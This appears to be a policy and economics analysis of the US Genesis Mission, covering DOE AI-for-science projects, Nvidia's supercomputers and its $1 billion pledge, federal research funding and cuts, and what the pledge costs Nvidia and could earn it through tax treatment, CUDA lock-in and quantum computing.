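Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads MOAT-Core, which will develop shared AI software to design and run particle accelerators across the national laboratories. An accelerator uses magnets and electric fields to steer a beam of particles, and operators may have to adjust hundreds of settings to get a good beam. AI can learn how the settings affect the beam and then choose the next adjustment. Faster tuning would leave more time for experiments, which matters because scientists from many fields compete to use these machines. The department's March slides already listed an accelerator project called MOAT as under way.

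The University of California San Diego leads a project to expand the database of known RNA structures five-fold and use it to train AI models. The longer-term aim is to engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. RNA is a chain molecule that carries genetic information and, like a protein, folds into shapes that affect what it does. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had already worked out many of them by experiment. Biologists know far fewer RNA structures, so more computing alone would probably not produce an equivalent model for RNA.

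### Nvidia's part in the projects

Nvidia says it collaborates on several of the October Phase II awards, but it is unclear which ones, because the department's short descriptions generally name each project's leader but not its partners.

The four fields that Nvidia listed suggest candidates. The SPARC twin is a fusion project, and MOAT-Core covers accelerator design. In microelectronics, Fermilab leads AXESS, which will use AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. In quantum computing, Harvard leads a project on error correction, for which Nvidia already sells hardware and software. These projects match only by subject, which does not show what Nvidia does on any of the teams or whether it receives public money for that work.

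### The Consortium and its rules

The Genesis Mission Consortium channels the companies' tools and computing, finds partners for teams that want to apply for funding, executes agreements, and acts as a single point of access to its members. It also has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing, and robotics.

A team can win a research award without belonging to the Consortium, and winning does not make it a member. Non-members can also use the matchmaking service. A university therefore does not have to join a body full of technology companies to get federal money, which removes one possible objection to the arrangement.

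The size of the Consortium is uncertain. Burt says it has more than 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. But the Department of Energy gives these figures for the institutions taking part in the July projects, so Burt seems to have confused the two groups. The department's *Genesis Mission* website lists Nvidia, OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle as collaborators in the programme. In its slides and answers to applicants, the department explains what the Consortium does, but not who sits on its board, who admits members or how it settles conflicts of interest.

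The order requires Wright to write policies on who owns inventions, who can license and commercialise them, and how to protect trade secrets. He must also set uniform security standards for outside users and procedures for vetting them. None of these tasks has a due date, unlike those in the table of deadlines.

These rules matter because several organisations may contribute to one discovery. If the AXIS team finds an excellent ligand, a company's AI model may have suggested it, a government supercomputer may have simulated it, and a robot at a national laboratory may have made it, while a university employs the chemist in charge. Each of the four could have some claim to the profits. To address this problem, the order calls for a policy on inventions from "AI-directed experiments".

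For now, much probably depends on each project's contract. The Department of Energy makes its awards under "other transaction" authority, which frees it from many of the standard rules for federal grants and contracts. Under an ordinary grant, a university can usually keep the rights to its inventions. Here the parties have more room to negotiate, and the department's funding notice, *The Genesis Mission*, includes a sample agreement as a starting point. A department team is also working on standard intellectual property wording for what it calls "lightweight agreements" between companies and laboratories. This flexibility can get projects started sooner, but a small university may struggle to negotiate with a large company's lawyers.

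### The Nvidia machines at the laboratories

The programme also depends on new supercomputers. In October 2025 the department announced nine, including Nvidia's seven. The figures below come from UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*, Zhang's *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (2025) and the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). A dash means the sources give no figure or date.

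| System | Laboratory | Nvidia chips | Purpose | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | AI for science | – |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | AI for science | 2026 |
| Minerva and Tara | Argonne | – | AI prediction | – |
| Janus | Argonne | – | Training people in AI and supercomputing | – |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin, number not given | Nuclear weapons simulation | 2027–28 |
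| Vision | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin, number not given | AI research for security, materials and energy | 2027–28 |

Nvidia and Oracle are building two supercomputers for the department, Equinox and Solstice, the second of which will be its largest. As a first step, Oracle gave the department's researchers immediate access to its own computers. Equinox was due in 2026, but it is unclear whether it is running yet.

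Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is building the two Los Alamos systems around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Mission will help scientists check, without test explosions, that nuclear weapons still work, and its designers want it to be four times as fast as Crossroads, the machine it replaces, ExecutiveGov reports. In October 2025, both machines were due to start work in 2027. By July 2026, the department expected full deployment "in 2027 and 2028", so at least part of the project seems to have slipped. The first Vera Rubin server was expected at Los Alamos that summer for testing.

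Nobody has published a full account of who pays for these machines. Zhang found that the October 2025 announcements did not include the companies' share of the cost, and the laboratories' spokespeople would not add details. Los Alamos said only that its project would rely on "anticipated future funding" from Congress. Solstice uses what the department calls a new public-private partnership model, "including industry investments and use cases", according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*.

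That phrase probably means that companies will contribute money or equipment in return for using part of the machine. Usually, the department pays for a supercomputer and scientists compete for time on it, mostly through peer review. Under the new model, a company might install its own chips at a laboratory, which would supply the site and power, and the two would divide the computing time. The announcements do not say whether Solstice works this way, who will own it or how much of its time will go to public research.

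The companies' share of Solstice's time matters a great deal because the machine is so large. Solstice will have ten times as many GPUs as Equinox, of the same generation, so every ten percentage points of its time is roughly equivalent to the whole of Equinox, or about 88 million GPU-hours a year. If the companies took half, they and the scientists would each have the equivalent of five Equinoxes on a government site. That could be a good deal for the public, depending on what the companies pay, but that figure is also missing.

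### Warren's objection to relying on Nvidia

Critics have said more about the department's dependence on Nvidia than about how it chose its partners. In April 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Wright and defence secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). SchedMD is the main developer of Slurm, a program that decides when and where jobs run on a supercomputer. More than 60% of the world's most powerful supercomputers use Slurm, including machines with chips from Nvidia's rivals.

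Warren argues that Nvidia could give its own chips priority when it fixes bugs or adds features, and let Slurm get worse on AMD's. Nvidia now employs the experts whom laboratories call when Slurm fails. A laboratory might then choose Nvidia's next chip because other chips have become harder to run. Los Alamos said in its technical requirements for a new weapons supercomputer that it expected to use Slurm and buy support directly from SchedMD.

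The letter's claim that the purchase turns free software into a proprietary product is overstated, because Warren also acknowledges that Nvidia has promised to keep distributing Slurm for free. The stronger concern is that the promise may not cover every future feature. Warren also describes what Nvidia could do, without evidence that it has done any of it. Still, Nvidia has an incentive to do so, and a laboratory that has built its routines around Slurm can't replace it quickly.

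The department has also bought from other suppliers. The other two machines in the October 2025 announcement, Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, are joint projects with AMD and HPE, with more than $1 billion of public and private investment. But having a second chip supplier only partly addresses Warren's concerns, since Nvidia's control of Slurm could affect AMD machines too. Warren asked both departments how they would preserve competition when they buy supercomputers, and whether their contracts require Nvidia to keep Slurm open and neutral between suppliers. The letter set a deadline of 5 May, and it is unclear whether either department responded.

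## How much public money stands behind the push?

The Department of Energy's project awards are a small part of the public money the administration counts towards the Genesis Mission. On 22 July 2026, the day the department chose its first projects, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. More than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the number of agencies as 20. The White House announcement does not break down the total by agency or year.

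The agencies' own figures account for about $3.6 billion of it. The figures below come from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026); Skinner (2026), who writes for the innovation-policy group SSTI; and the *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. A dash means the sources give no period.

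| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 | AI, quantum computing, biotechnology |
| NIH | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Six biomedical challenges |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $400 million | Four years | 20 laboratories that scientists can run remotely |
| NSF | $83 million | – | Research data centres |
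| NSF | $100 million | Proposals due 4 November 2026 | Datasets for training AI |
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | Nine months to three years | July project awards |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "The next few years" | Space research |

That leaves roughly $1.4 billion unexplained. Adding the Department of Energy's December 2025 platform awards ($320 million) and its request for a new AI and quantum office ($1.2 billion) would bring the total to about $5.15 billion, which fits "more than $5 billion". This is only a guess, but if it is right, Congress had not approved almost a quarter of the headline sum.

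The Defense Department is the largest known contributor, and most of its money falls in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. One of its main projects is DB-FORGE, a biosecurity computing system it is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Skinner puts the system's budget at $30 million in 2026, rising to a projected $150 million in 2027. Skinner also describes the 278 July projects as "sharing up to $5 billion", which can't be right, because AIP notes that the largest award, $60 million, is about a fifth of the total for those projects. That puts the total at around $300 million.

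### New money and new labels

An agency can reach a large Genesis figure by getting extra money from Congress or by counting research it would have paid for anyway. Suppose an office has $100 million for physics grants and moves $10 million of it into a Genesis competition. The Genesis total rises by $10 million, but the office still spends $100 million on research, and physicists outside the competition now share $90 million.

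Much of the $5 billion looks like the second kind. The NIH describes its $1.2 billion as "obligated FY26 and planned FY27 funding aligned to these challenge areas". A children's cancer grant that the NIH awarded months before it joined the programme could fit that description. The NIH also promised new funding opportunities, but listed them separately and gave no amount. The NSF has told researchers to send Genesis proposals through its existing programmes, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies.

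The evidence is most detailed for the Department of Energy. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the department "recolored" existing research money as Genesis funding. For example, the $320 million package of December 2025 included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion machine in San Diego. Lockwood believes the $293 million competition also drew on other offices' research budgets, but he doesn't document this.

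IFP similarly traces most of the money in both sums to the department's regular appropriations. The clearest new money it identifies is $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency in Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. Together they total $265 million, or about 5% of the July headline figure.

The true share of new money is probably higher, because the Defense Department may get a substantial increase in 2027, but Congress has not yet passed the 2027 budget. A stopgap law funds the government at 2026 rates until 11 December and generally bars agencies from starting new programmes, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). So the Defense Department's $1.3 billion was mostly a plan when Kratsios announced it, and it is still mostly a plan in early December.

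Relabelling existing money can still be useful. If it gets a medical researcher onto a supercomputer that only physicists used before, the same money may well produce better science. But it doesn't pay for the additional research that a reader would expect from the "$5 billion" figure.

### The partners' $800 million

Companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million by the same day, including computing, credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department counted 63 Consortium members: 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 outside organisations.

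The department did not list the pledges by company, but two are known. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to measure language model use. Burt reports that Microsoft promised $60 million, including $40 million in credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support.

It is unclear how much these promises overlap with the $2.4 billion that eleven companies pledged in October. Google's October figure of $150 million could include its $40 million from July or be additional to it. Microsoft is not on the October list, so the list can't be a running total of all company pledges. The two rounds would total about $2.5 billion if all the July money except Microsoft's was counted again in October, or $3.2 billion if none of it was. Nvidia had signed a memorandum with the department before July, but no published figure shows whether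 part of its $1 billion was already in the earlier total.

### Science budgets and the proposed cuts

The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development, about half of it through the Defense Department. Nvidia's $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or 0.1% of the federal total. Agencies won't spend all of the government's own $5 billion in one year, but even if they did, it would be only 2.5% of that total.

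Single agencies make a better comparison. The table gives the president's requests and Congress's figures in billions of dollars. The NSF's 2027 figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. Those for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, come from the department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. A dash means the sources give no figure.

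| Agency | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.83 |
| NIH | about 27.5 | about 48 | – | – | – |
| Office of Science | about 7.1 | 8.24 | 7.14 | 8.53 | – |

For 2026, Trump asked for deep cuts to the NSF and the NIH, and Congress refused them. It did trim the NSF's budget from about $9.06 billion to $8.75 billion, a loss of some $310 million a year that Nvidia's $200 million would not cover. McCarty (2025) reported in *NIH to receive a $400M boost under Senate spending bill* that senators wanted to add $400 million to the NIH's budget, which the president had proposed cutting by about $20 billion.

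The 2027 requests follow the same pattern. The House bill would still cut the NSF by 20%, while the Senate bill would raise its budget slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its NIH funding bill until 16 November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation says the Senate keeps most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels, so a very large cut to the NIH looks unlikely there.

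Nvidia's $200 million a year compares with these budgets as follows. The proposed NIH cut is for 2026, and the other two cuts are for 2027.

| Agency | Share of 2026 budget | Proposed cut | Share of proposed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 2.3% | $4.79 billion | 4% |
| NIH | 0.4% | about $20 billion | 1% |
| Office of Science | 2.4% | $1.10 billion | 18% |

These percentages overstate the pledge because they count Nvidia's valuation of it as cash and compare the whole $200 million with each agency separately, though Nvidia can spend it only once. The NSF and Office of Science cuts total $5.89 billion, and $200 million is 3.4% of that.

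The Office of Science request would also shift money from research to supercomputers. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports proposed cuts of 54% to biological and environmental research and 20% to basic energy sciences, which covers chemistry and materials. Even computing research would shrink. The new AI and quantum office would get $1.2 billion, partly to run three supercomputers and upgrade their buildings and power supply. Two of the three, Equinox and Solstice, use Nvidia's chips.

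With that $1.2 billion included, the request comes to $8.34 billion, slightly more than the Office of Science received in 2026. According to Zhang, the $1.2 billion comes from unspent funds for hydrogen projects, so it can be spent only once. An official could still use the total to argue that the administration is redirecting the department's science funding rather than cutting it. The House bill instead gives the new office nothing and raises the Office of Science's budget by $275 million.

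The Department of Energy is requesting $53.91 billion overall, an increase of $4.81 billion, according to its *Budget in Brief*. Of the total, $32.8 billion is for the nuclear weapons agency.

### Money that agencies don't spend

An agency can spend less than its enacted budget allows. The Stand Up for Science Foundation says concern about this is growing in Congress and links to an October report in *Chemical & Engineering News* that the NSF had withheld $1 billion. That is more than a tenth of the agency's 2026 budget and equal to Nvidia's five-year pledge. It is unclear whether the NSF has since released the money.

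Terminated grants affect the totals less directly. If the NIH cancels a $2 million grant in March and awards the money to another team in August, its yearly total doesn't change, though the first team has lost its project. The total falls only if the agency doesn't re-award the money before its authority to do so expires. According to AIP's July newsletter, *Science* reported that the NIH was again terminating grants, and *Stat* reported that federal grants worth $109 million for research on health care quality had ended early. Courts have reversed some cancellations. In July, for example, a judge ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to administer grants it had cut illegally.

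Slow approvals have a similar effect, since an agency that falls behind may not spend all its money by the end of September. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, promised House members that the agency would speed up approvals and spend all its 2026 funds, according to Zhang's news service. The Senate's 2027 bills would make agencies report more on their spending plans, which suggests that senators don't think such promises are enough.

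### The case for funding research differently

The administration responds to complaints about budgets by arguing that the system spends badly. This is the theme of *Science: A New Golden Age*, the 123-page report that Kratsios (2026) addressed to Trump the day before the July summit. The report deliberately echoes *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote for President Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1945 and which became the blueprint for federal funding of university research.

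According to Cobb (2026), in *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*, Kratsios credits the post-war system with decades of American leadership but argues that the world has changed. In 1945 it seemed natural for government to pay for basic research and for industry to turn it into products later. Companies now pay for much research themselves, ideas move in both directions between laboratory and market, and other countries compete harder. He also cites AI as a reason to redesign the system.

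Kratsios's main complaint is that money goes to established institutions instead of individuals with bold ideas. He partly blames peer review, in which a panel of scientists scores each proposal, because it tends to favour projects that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers each give two proposals a mark out of 5. A safe proposal that gets five 4s averages 4, so it beats a strange one that gets two 5s and three 2s and averages 3.2, even though two experts thought the strange one outstanding. Kratsios wants agencies to try "golden tickets", which would let a reviewer recommend such a proposal despite the panel's low score. Other ideas include prizes, faster grants and more support for start-ups and independent research organisations.

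He also wants to cut indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. At a rate of 50%, a grant with $100,000 of direct research costs brings the university another $50,000. At 15% it would bring $15,000, and the university would have to find the other $35,000 or do without. Kratsios says the savings should go to scientific infrastructure.

Agencies have begun to act on the report. Under a memorandum, they had 90 days to plan how to carry out the report's priorities and were required to use it in their 2028 budget requests, AIP reports. At the October summit, the Department of Energy launched a golden ticket pilot and an initiative to study how research works, and announced $96 million for 67 early-career scientists, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

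The argument about peer review is fairly persuasive whatever one thinks of the administration, but none of these reforms requires a smaller budget. Riskier projects fail more often, so an agency that wants to fund more of them arguably needs more money or must give up some safer work. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) calls the report unexpected from an administration that has proposed "crippling funding cuts". Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* reports that the stopgap law pauses a rule, also proposed by the administration, that would give political appointees more control over science grants. The rule would give more influence to officials who may have no expertise, unlike a golden ticket, which gives it to an expert with an unusual opinion.

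### Addition or distraction?

Supporters of the company pledges can make a good case that the pledges add to public science, because whatever Nvidia delivers comes on top of public budgets if those stay roughly level. Congress sets those budgets and has rejected the deepest proposed cuts. It gave the NSF more than twice what Trump requested for 2026, and the House wants to raise the Office of Science's budget in 2027.

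The pledge is large compared with public spending on computing and AI. That may be a better comparison than an agency's whole budget, most of which goes on things that Nvidia doesn't offer. The NSF's remote laboratories will cost $100 million a year, half the yearly average of Nvidia's pledge. By April, the Department of Energy had announced just $40 million for the American Science Cloud. A biologist who needs 500 GPUs for a month could easily gain more from Nvidia than from a 2% increase in the NSF's budget.

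Critics can point out that in a single year, the administration asked Congress to cut $5.89 billion from the NSF and the Office of Science. That is almost two and a half times the $2.4 billion that the eleven companies pledged in October, which covers several years and includes computing credits at prices the companies choose. The pledges also cover different things from the proposed cuts. The 2027 request would close the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and end most of the Department of Energy's atmospheric research. A chip company is unlikely to fund either, and computing credits can't pay a laboratory technician. On this view, the summit let the administration present itself as a patron of science while it sought deep cuts to science funding.

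The enacted figures support the first argument, while the requests support the second. There is no evidence that the pledges have changed anyone's vote. Trump made his 2027 request in April, six months before Nvidia's announcement, and the Senate's NSF bill, released about a month after the summit, did not cut the agency's funding. So the pledges don't seem to have weakened support for public funding in the Senate.

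The House and Senate still have to agree on the NSF's budget. If they settle on the House figure, the agency will lose $1.75 billion a year, almost nine times the annual value of Nvidia's pledge.

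## What does the pledge cost Nvidia, and what can it earn from it?

Nvidia can probably deliver its $1 billion pledge for much less than $1 billion, because it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. Its gross margin, the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it, was 74.8% in the three months to 25 October 2026. Revenue in that quarter was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in about 93% of the revenue, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026).

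### The cost of free chips

Suppose Nvidia gives away goods that it values at V, and its gross margin is g. Making the goods then costs (1 − g)V. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $200 million a year, so the cost would be:

(1 − 0.748) × $200 million = $50.4 million a year

That is $252 million over five years. At its current rate, Nvidia takes in $50.4 million in slightly less than an hour.

This estimate is rough because the 74.8% margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells. The company expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of its filing. At 71.5%, the yearly cost would be $57 million. Nvidia might also value the goods at list prices that its customers rarely pay. If list prices were 25% above its usual selling prices, goods listed at $200 million would normally sell for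 $160 million and, at a 74.8% margin, cost about $40 million to make.

The formula also assumes that the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If buyers are waiting for every chip, Nvidia loses a sale whenever it gives one to a university. Its manufacturing costs are the same whether it sells the chip or donates it, so it loses the full sale price, and the pledge would then cost $200 million a year.

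One formula covers both cases. If Nvidia would otherwise have sold a share p of the donated chips, the cost is (1 − g + gp)V. That is $50 million if it would have sold none of them (p = 0), about $125 million if it would have sold half, and $200 million if it would have sold all of them (p = 1).

At the moment, p is probably high. Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in a single quarter, and its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. A company with unsold stock would probably not order so much.

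But a customer who has to wait may still buy from Nvidia. If the donated chips delay $200 million of orders by three months, Nvidia gets its gross profit of about $150 million a quarter late. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that delay costs it less than $2 million, which brings the total cost of the pledge to about $52 million. The pledge costs the full $200 million only if the waiting customer buys from a rival or gives up. The cost therefore depends less on whether chips are scarce today than on whether Nvidia can catch up with demand later, and five years gives it a long time to do so.

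### Cash, shares and credits

Nvidia hasn't said how much of the pledge will be hardware, and the other forms have quite different costs. The table shows what $200 million would cost Nvidia before tax.

| Form | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Cash that recipients spend elsewhere | $200 million |
| Cash that recipients spend on Nvidia's chips | About $50 million, if the chips had no other buyer |
| Chips that had no other buyer | About $50 million |
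| Chips that another customer would have bought | Up to $200 million |
| Shares in a start-up | Nothing at first if the price is fair, then a gain or a loss |
| Computing credits | The cost of supplying the hours that scientists use |

Cash is the most useful form of support for a university, which can spend it on salaries or on AMD's chips. If the university buys Nvidia's chips instead, Nvidia gets the money back and its only cost is making the chips.

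When Nvidia buys shares, it swaps one asset for another. In September 2025, for example, its venture arm bought shares in three quantum computing companies, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and QuEra. If Nvidia counted a $50 million purchase of this kind towards the pledge, it would still make $100 million if the shares tripled in value, or lose the $50 million if the start-up failed.

Credits could be the cheapest form of contribution, partly because those that scientists never use cost Nvidia nothing. Nvidia had $29 billion in cloud agreements in August, according to GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Under such agreements, it rents computing time from cloud companies, many of which bought their chips from Nvidia. If it has already committed to pay for hours that its own engineers don't need, it could pass them on to scientists at almost no extra cost. Nvidia hasn't said where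 the computing time will come from, so this is an inference from how the agreements work.

### How US tax law would treat the pledge

Section 170(e)(4) of the US tax code gives companies a larger deduction for equipment they donate to universities for research. Normally a company that donates its own products can deduct only what they cost to make. For research equipment, it can add half the difference between cost and market value, up to a total deduction of twice the cost. For chips that cost $50.4 million to make and sell for $200 million, the formula gives $125.2 million, but the limit reduces the deduction to $100.8 million. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, that would save Nvidia about $21 million.

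The conditions are fairly strict. The company must have built the equipment itself and must donate it within two years of finishing it. The university must be the first to use the equipment, and must use almost all of it for research or research training in the physical or biological sciences in the United States. Some non-profit research organisations also qualify as recipients, but cloud companies don't. Donations of computing time don't qualify, because the recipient has to get the equipment.

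Nvidia is probably too profitable to benefit from a tax deduction. Under Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, a company can deduct only the part of its yearly donations that exceeds 1% of its taxable income. This floor applies to tax years that start in 2026 or later, so it covers the whole pledge. Nvidia's taxable income is not public, but its operating income was $141 billion in the six months to October. Even if its taxable income were only $100 billion a year, the floor would be $1 billion, and a deduction of $100.8 million would save Nvidia no tax unless its other donations that year exceeded about $900 million. A company can carry a deduction lost to the floor into later years only if its donations also exceed an upper limit of 10% of taxable income, and Nvidia's would fall far short of that.

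Nvidia could instead deduct the pledge as a business expense, which has no floor. A Treasury regulation allows a company to do this with a payment to a charity if the payment relates directly to its business and the company reasonably expects a financial return in proportion to it. Nvidia would then deduct the $50.4 million that the chips cost and save about $10.6 million in tax. It can't relabel a gift as a business expense to escape the limits on donations. Under these rules, Nvidia does better if it can show that it expects to make money from the pledge than if it gives the chips away out of generosity.

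Nvidia can keep the production cost of chips it makes and donates in the same year in its ordinary cost of sales, so it might deduct that cost even if it claims no donation. It gets no deduction when it buys shares. It is unclear which tax treatment Nvidia has chosen, or whether it has chosen one yet, because the answer depends on the unknown split between hardware, cash and credits.

On these assumptions, tax changes the cost by $10 million to $20 million a year. The uncertainty over lost sales is much larger.

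### Training people on CUDA

The most familiar commercial argument for gifts to universities is that students keep using the tools they learned on. For Nvidia, this argument depends on CUDA, the programming platform it released in 2007. CUDA lets programmers split a calculation among a GPU's thousands of small processors, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips. A doctoral student who learns to program on a donated Nvidia machine may later ask an employer for Nvidia hardware.

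Academic use of CUDA can be very valuable to Nvidia. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two of Nvidia's gaming cards. It beat its competitors by so much that much of the field adopted the same methods and hardware. Most of Nvidia's revenue today can be traced to that change.

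But Nvidia did not need donations to win academic users. Hinton told Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker* that in 2009, after advising a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, he asked the company for a free one and it refused. Researchers adopted CUDA because it worked and the cards were cheap, so the example is good evidence that academic users are valuable but poor evidence that gifts are.

Apple provides a closer parallel. In 1983, after California granted it a tax break, the company gave a computer to each of about 9,000 schools in the state, and it was strong in the education market for years afterwards. But Apple was already popular in schools, so nobody can say how many later sales the gift produced.

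Nvidia's management seems to think that spreading CUDA is worth money. According to the investor site Alpha Spread's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia's investments in partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic are partly meant to "expand CUDA's reach". Those are investments in large customers rather than gifts to students, but Nvidia could easily have the same motive for both.

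At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would need about $67 million of extra sales to recover $50.4 million. If each scientist trained on the donated machines later spent $100,000 on Nvidia products that would otherwise have gone to a rival, about 670 such people a year would cover the cost. That number is plausible for a national programme. But the donation may not change what they buy, because most of them would have learned on Nvidia's chips anyway, and many AI researchers now work in PyTorch, a programming framework that also runs on AMD's chips, without writing CUDA themselves.

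### Software that is expensive to move

Programs can tie a laboratory to Nvidia more firmly than habits do. Economists call it lock-in when the cost of switching suppliers keeps a customer with the one it has.

A climate research group with a large simulation written in CUDA can't simply move it to AMD's chips. The group has to translate the code, replace Nvidia's mathematical routines with AMD's, adjust the program until it runs fast again, and check that the new version still produces the same climate. AMD supplies a programming interface called HIP that closely resembles CUDA, and tools that translate much of the code automatically. Suppose the rest of the job takes two programmers six months and costs $200,000. If the group is buying a new computer and the Nvidia model costs $1 million, AMD must offer the same performance for less than $800,000 to win the order.

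Donated chips would increase this effect if research groups write new CUDA programs for them. Each new program makes it more expensive to switch to a rival's chips, which lets Nvidia charge more than its rivals for similar performance.

The same example also shows the limits of lock-in. For a company that spends $1 billion on chips, a $200,000 translation job is trivial, and even a $20 million job is only 2% of the order. Tunguz (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that Google, Amazon and Meta have all designed their own AI chips. Lock-in therefore affects small university groups most, while most of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers that can afford to switch. The pledge could protect Nvidia's position in science without doing much for its position in the wider market.

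National laboratories fall somewhere in between. They have big budgets, but also hundreds of programs that would each cost money to adapt to another company's chips. Still, Oak Ridge switched from Nvidia's GPUs in its Summit supercomputer to AMD's in Summit's successor, Frontier, which opened to users in 2023. The Department of Energy prepared for Frontier and other new machines through the seven-year Exascale Computing Project, which cost about $1.8 billion. Only part of that paid for moving code between chips, and the rest went on things like new scientific software. The total is therefore a very loose upper limit on the cost of switching, but it shows that a determined buyer can pay to switch.

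### Orders from the laboratories

A single order from a large laboratory could repay the pledge. At the current margin, Nvidia needs about $340 million in additional sales to cover the $252 million that $1 billion of chips would cost to make. If the pledge costs Nvidia the full $1 billion, it needs about $1.34 billion in additional sales.

Equinox and Solstice, the two large Argonne machines, will together have 110,000 GPUs. In 2024 Huang put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. At that price the chips would bring in $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion, but the actual price is unknown and companies may be paying for part of Solstice. Solstice will also use newer Vera Rubin chips instead of the Blackwell chips originally planned, according to Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*.

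In November 2025, Nvidia listed its seven laboratory supercomputers among its business highlights for the quarter, next to deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it clearly counts them as commercial successes. But these orders came a year before the pledge, so any return on the pledge has to come from the next round of machines.

The best available evidence on whether past suppliers win such rounds is quite old. In a 1993 paper in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, the economist Shane Greenstein studied federal agencies' purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s. He found that an agency was more likely to buy from a company whose machines it already had, even after he allowed for other influences on its choice. Compatibility with the old machines also mattered. Nvidia would hope for the same pattern. However, mainframe programs of that period were harder to move to other machines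 than most scientific software is now, and Greenstein studied machines that agencies had bought rather than received as gifts.

Donated equipment can also reduce Nvidia's sales. A university that was about to spend $2 million on Nvidia's chips may accept $2 million worth for free instead, and Nvidia would lose the sale. This is most likely where Nvidia is already strong, as it is in almost all American university computing.

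### Quantum computers that need its chips

Nvidia's interest in quantum computing comes from the conventional computers that have to work alongside quantum processors. There are two sources of demand.

One is design, since engineers simulate a quantum device before they build it. An exact simulation of 30 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, has to track about a billion numbers, which take up 17 gigabytes of memory. Each additional qubit doubles that, so 40 qubits need more than 17,000 gigabytes and a large set of GPUs.

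The other is error correction. A quantum computer runs repeated checks on itself, and a conventional computer works out from the results what went wrong. In some designs, a new round of results arrives about every microsecond. A conventional computer that takes 1.1 microseconds per round is about 91,000 rounds behind after one second, and the quantum computer has to wait for the conventional one to catch up. Error correction therefore creates demand for fast chips with a very quick connection to the quantum processor, which Nvidia's NVQLink design provides.

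The most recent example is Fermilab, where a new layer of Nvidia's quantum software shortened design work in September 2026, Constantin reports. If the software saves physicists time, they have a good reason to build more of their work on it, and it runs on Nvidia's chips. This could lock them in the way CUDA locked in its users, while the field still has few established habits.

One result from one laboratory is weak evidence for a business, especially as Fermilab had already helped Nvidia develop NVQLink. Designing a device faster also doesn't mean that it will perform better or that Fermilab will buy more GPUs. Nvidia doesn't report quantum computing revenue separately. It divides its revenue between data centres and "edge computing", which covers devices outside data centres, such as PCs and cars. Its revenue from quantum computing is presumably tiny at present, because few quantum computers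 exist and none has a large commercial workload.

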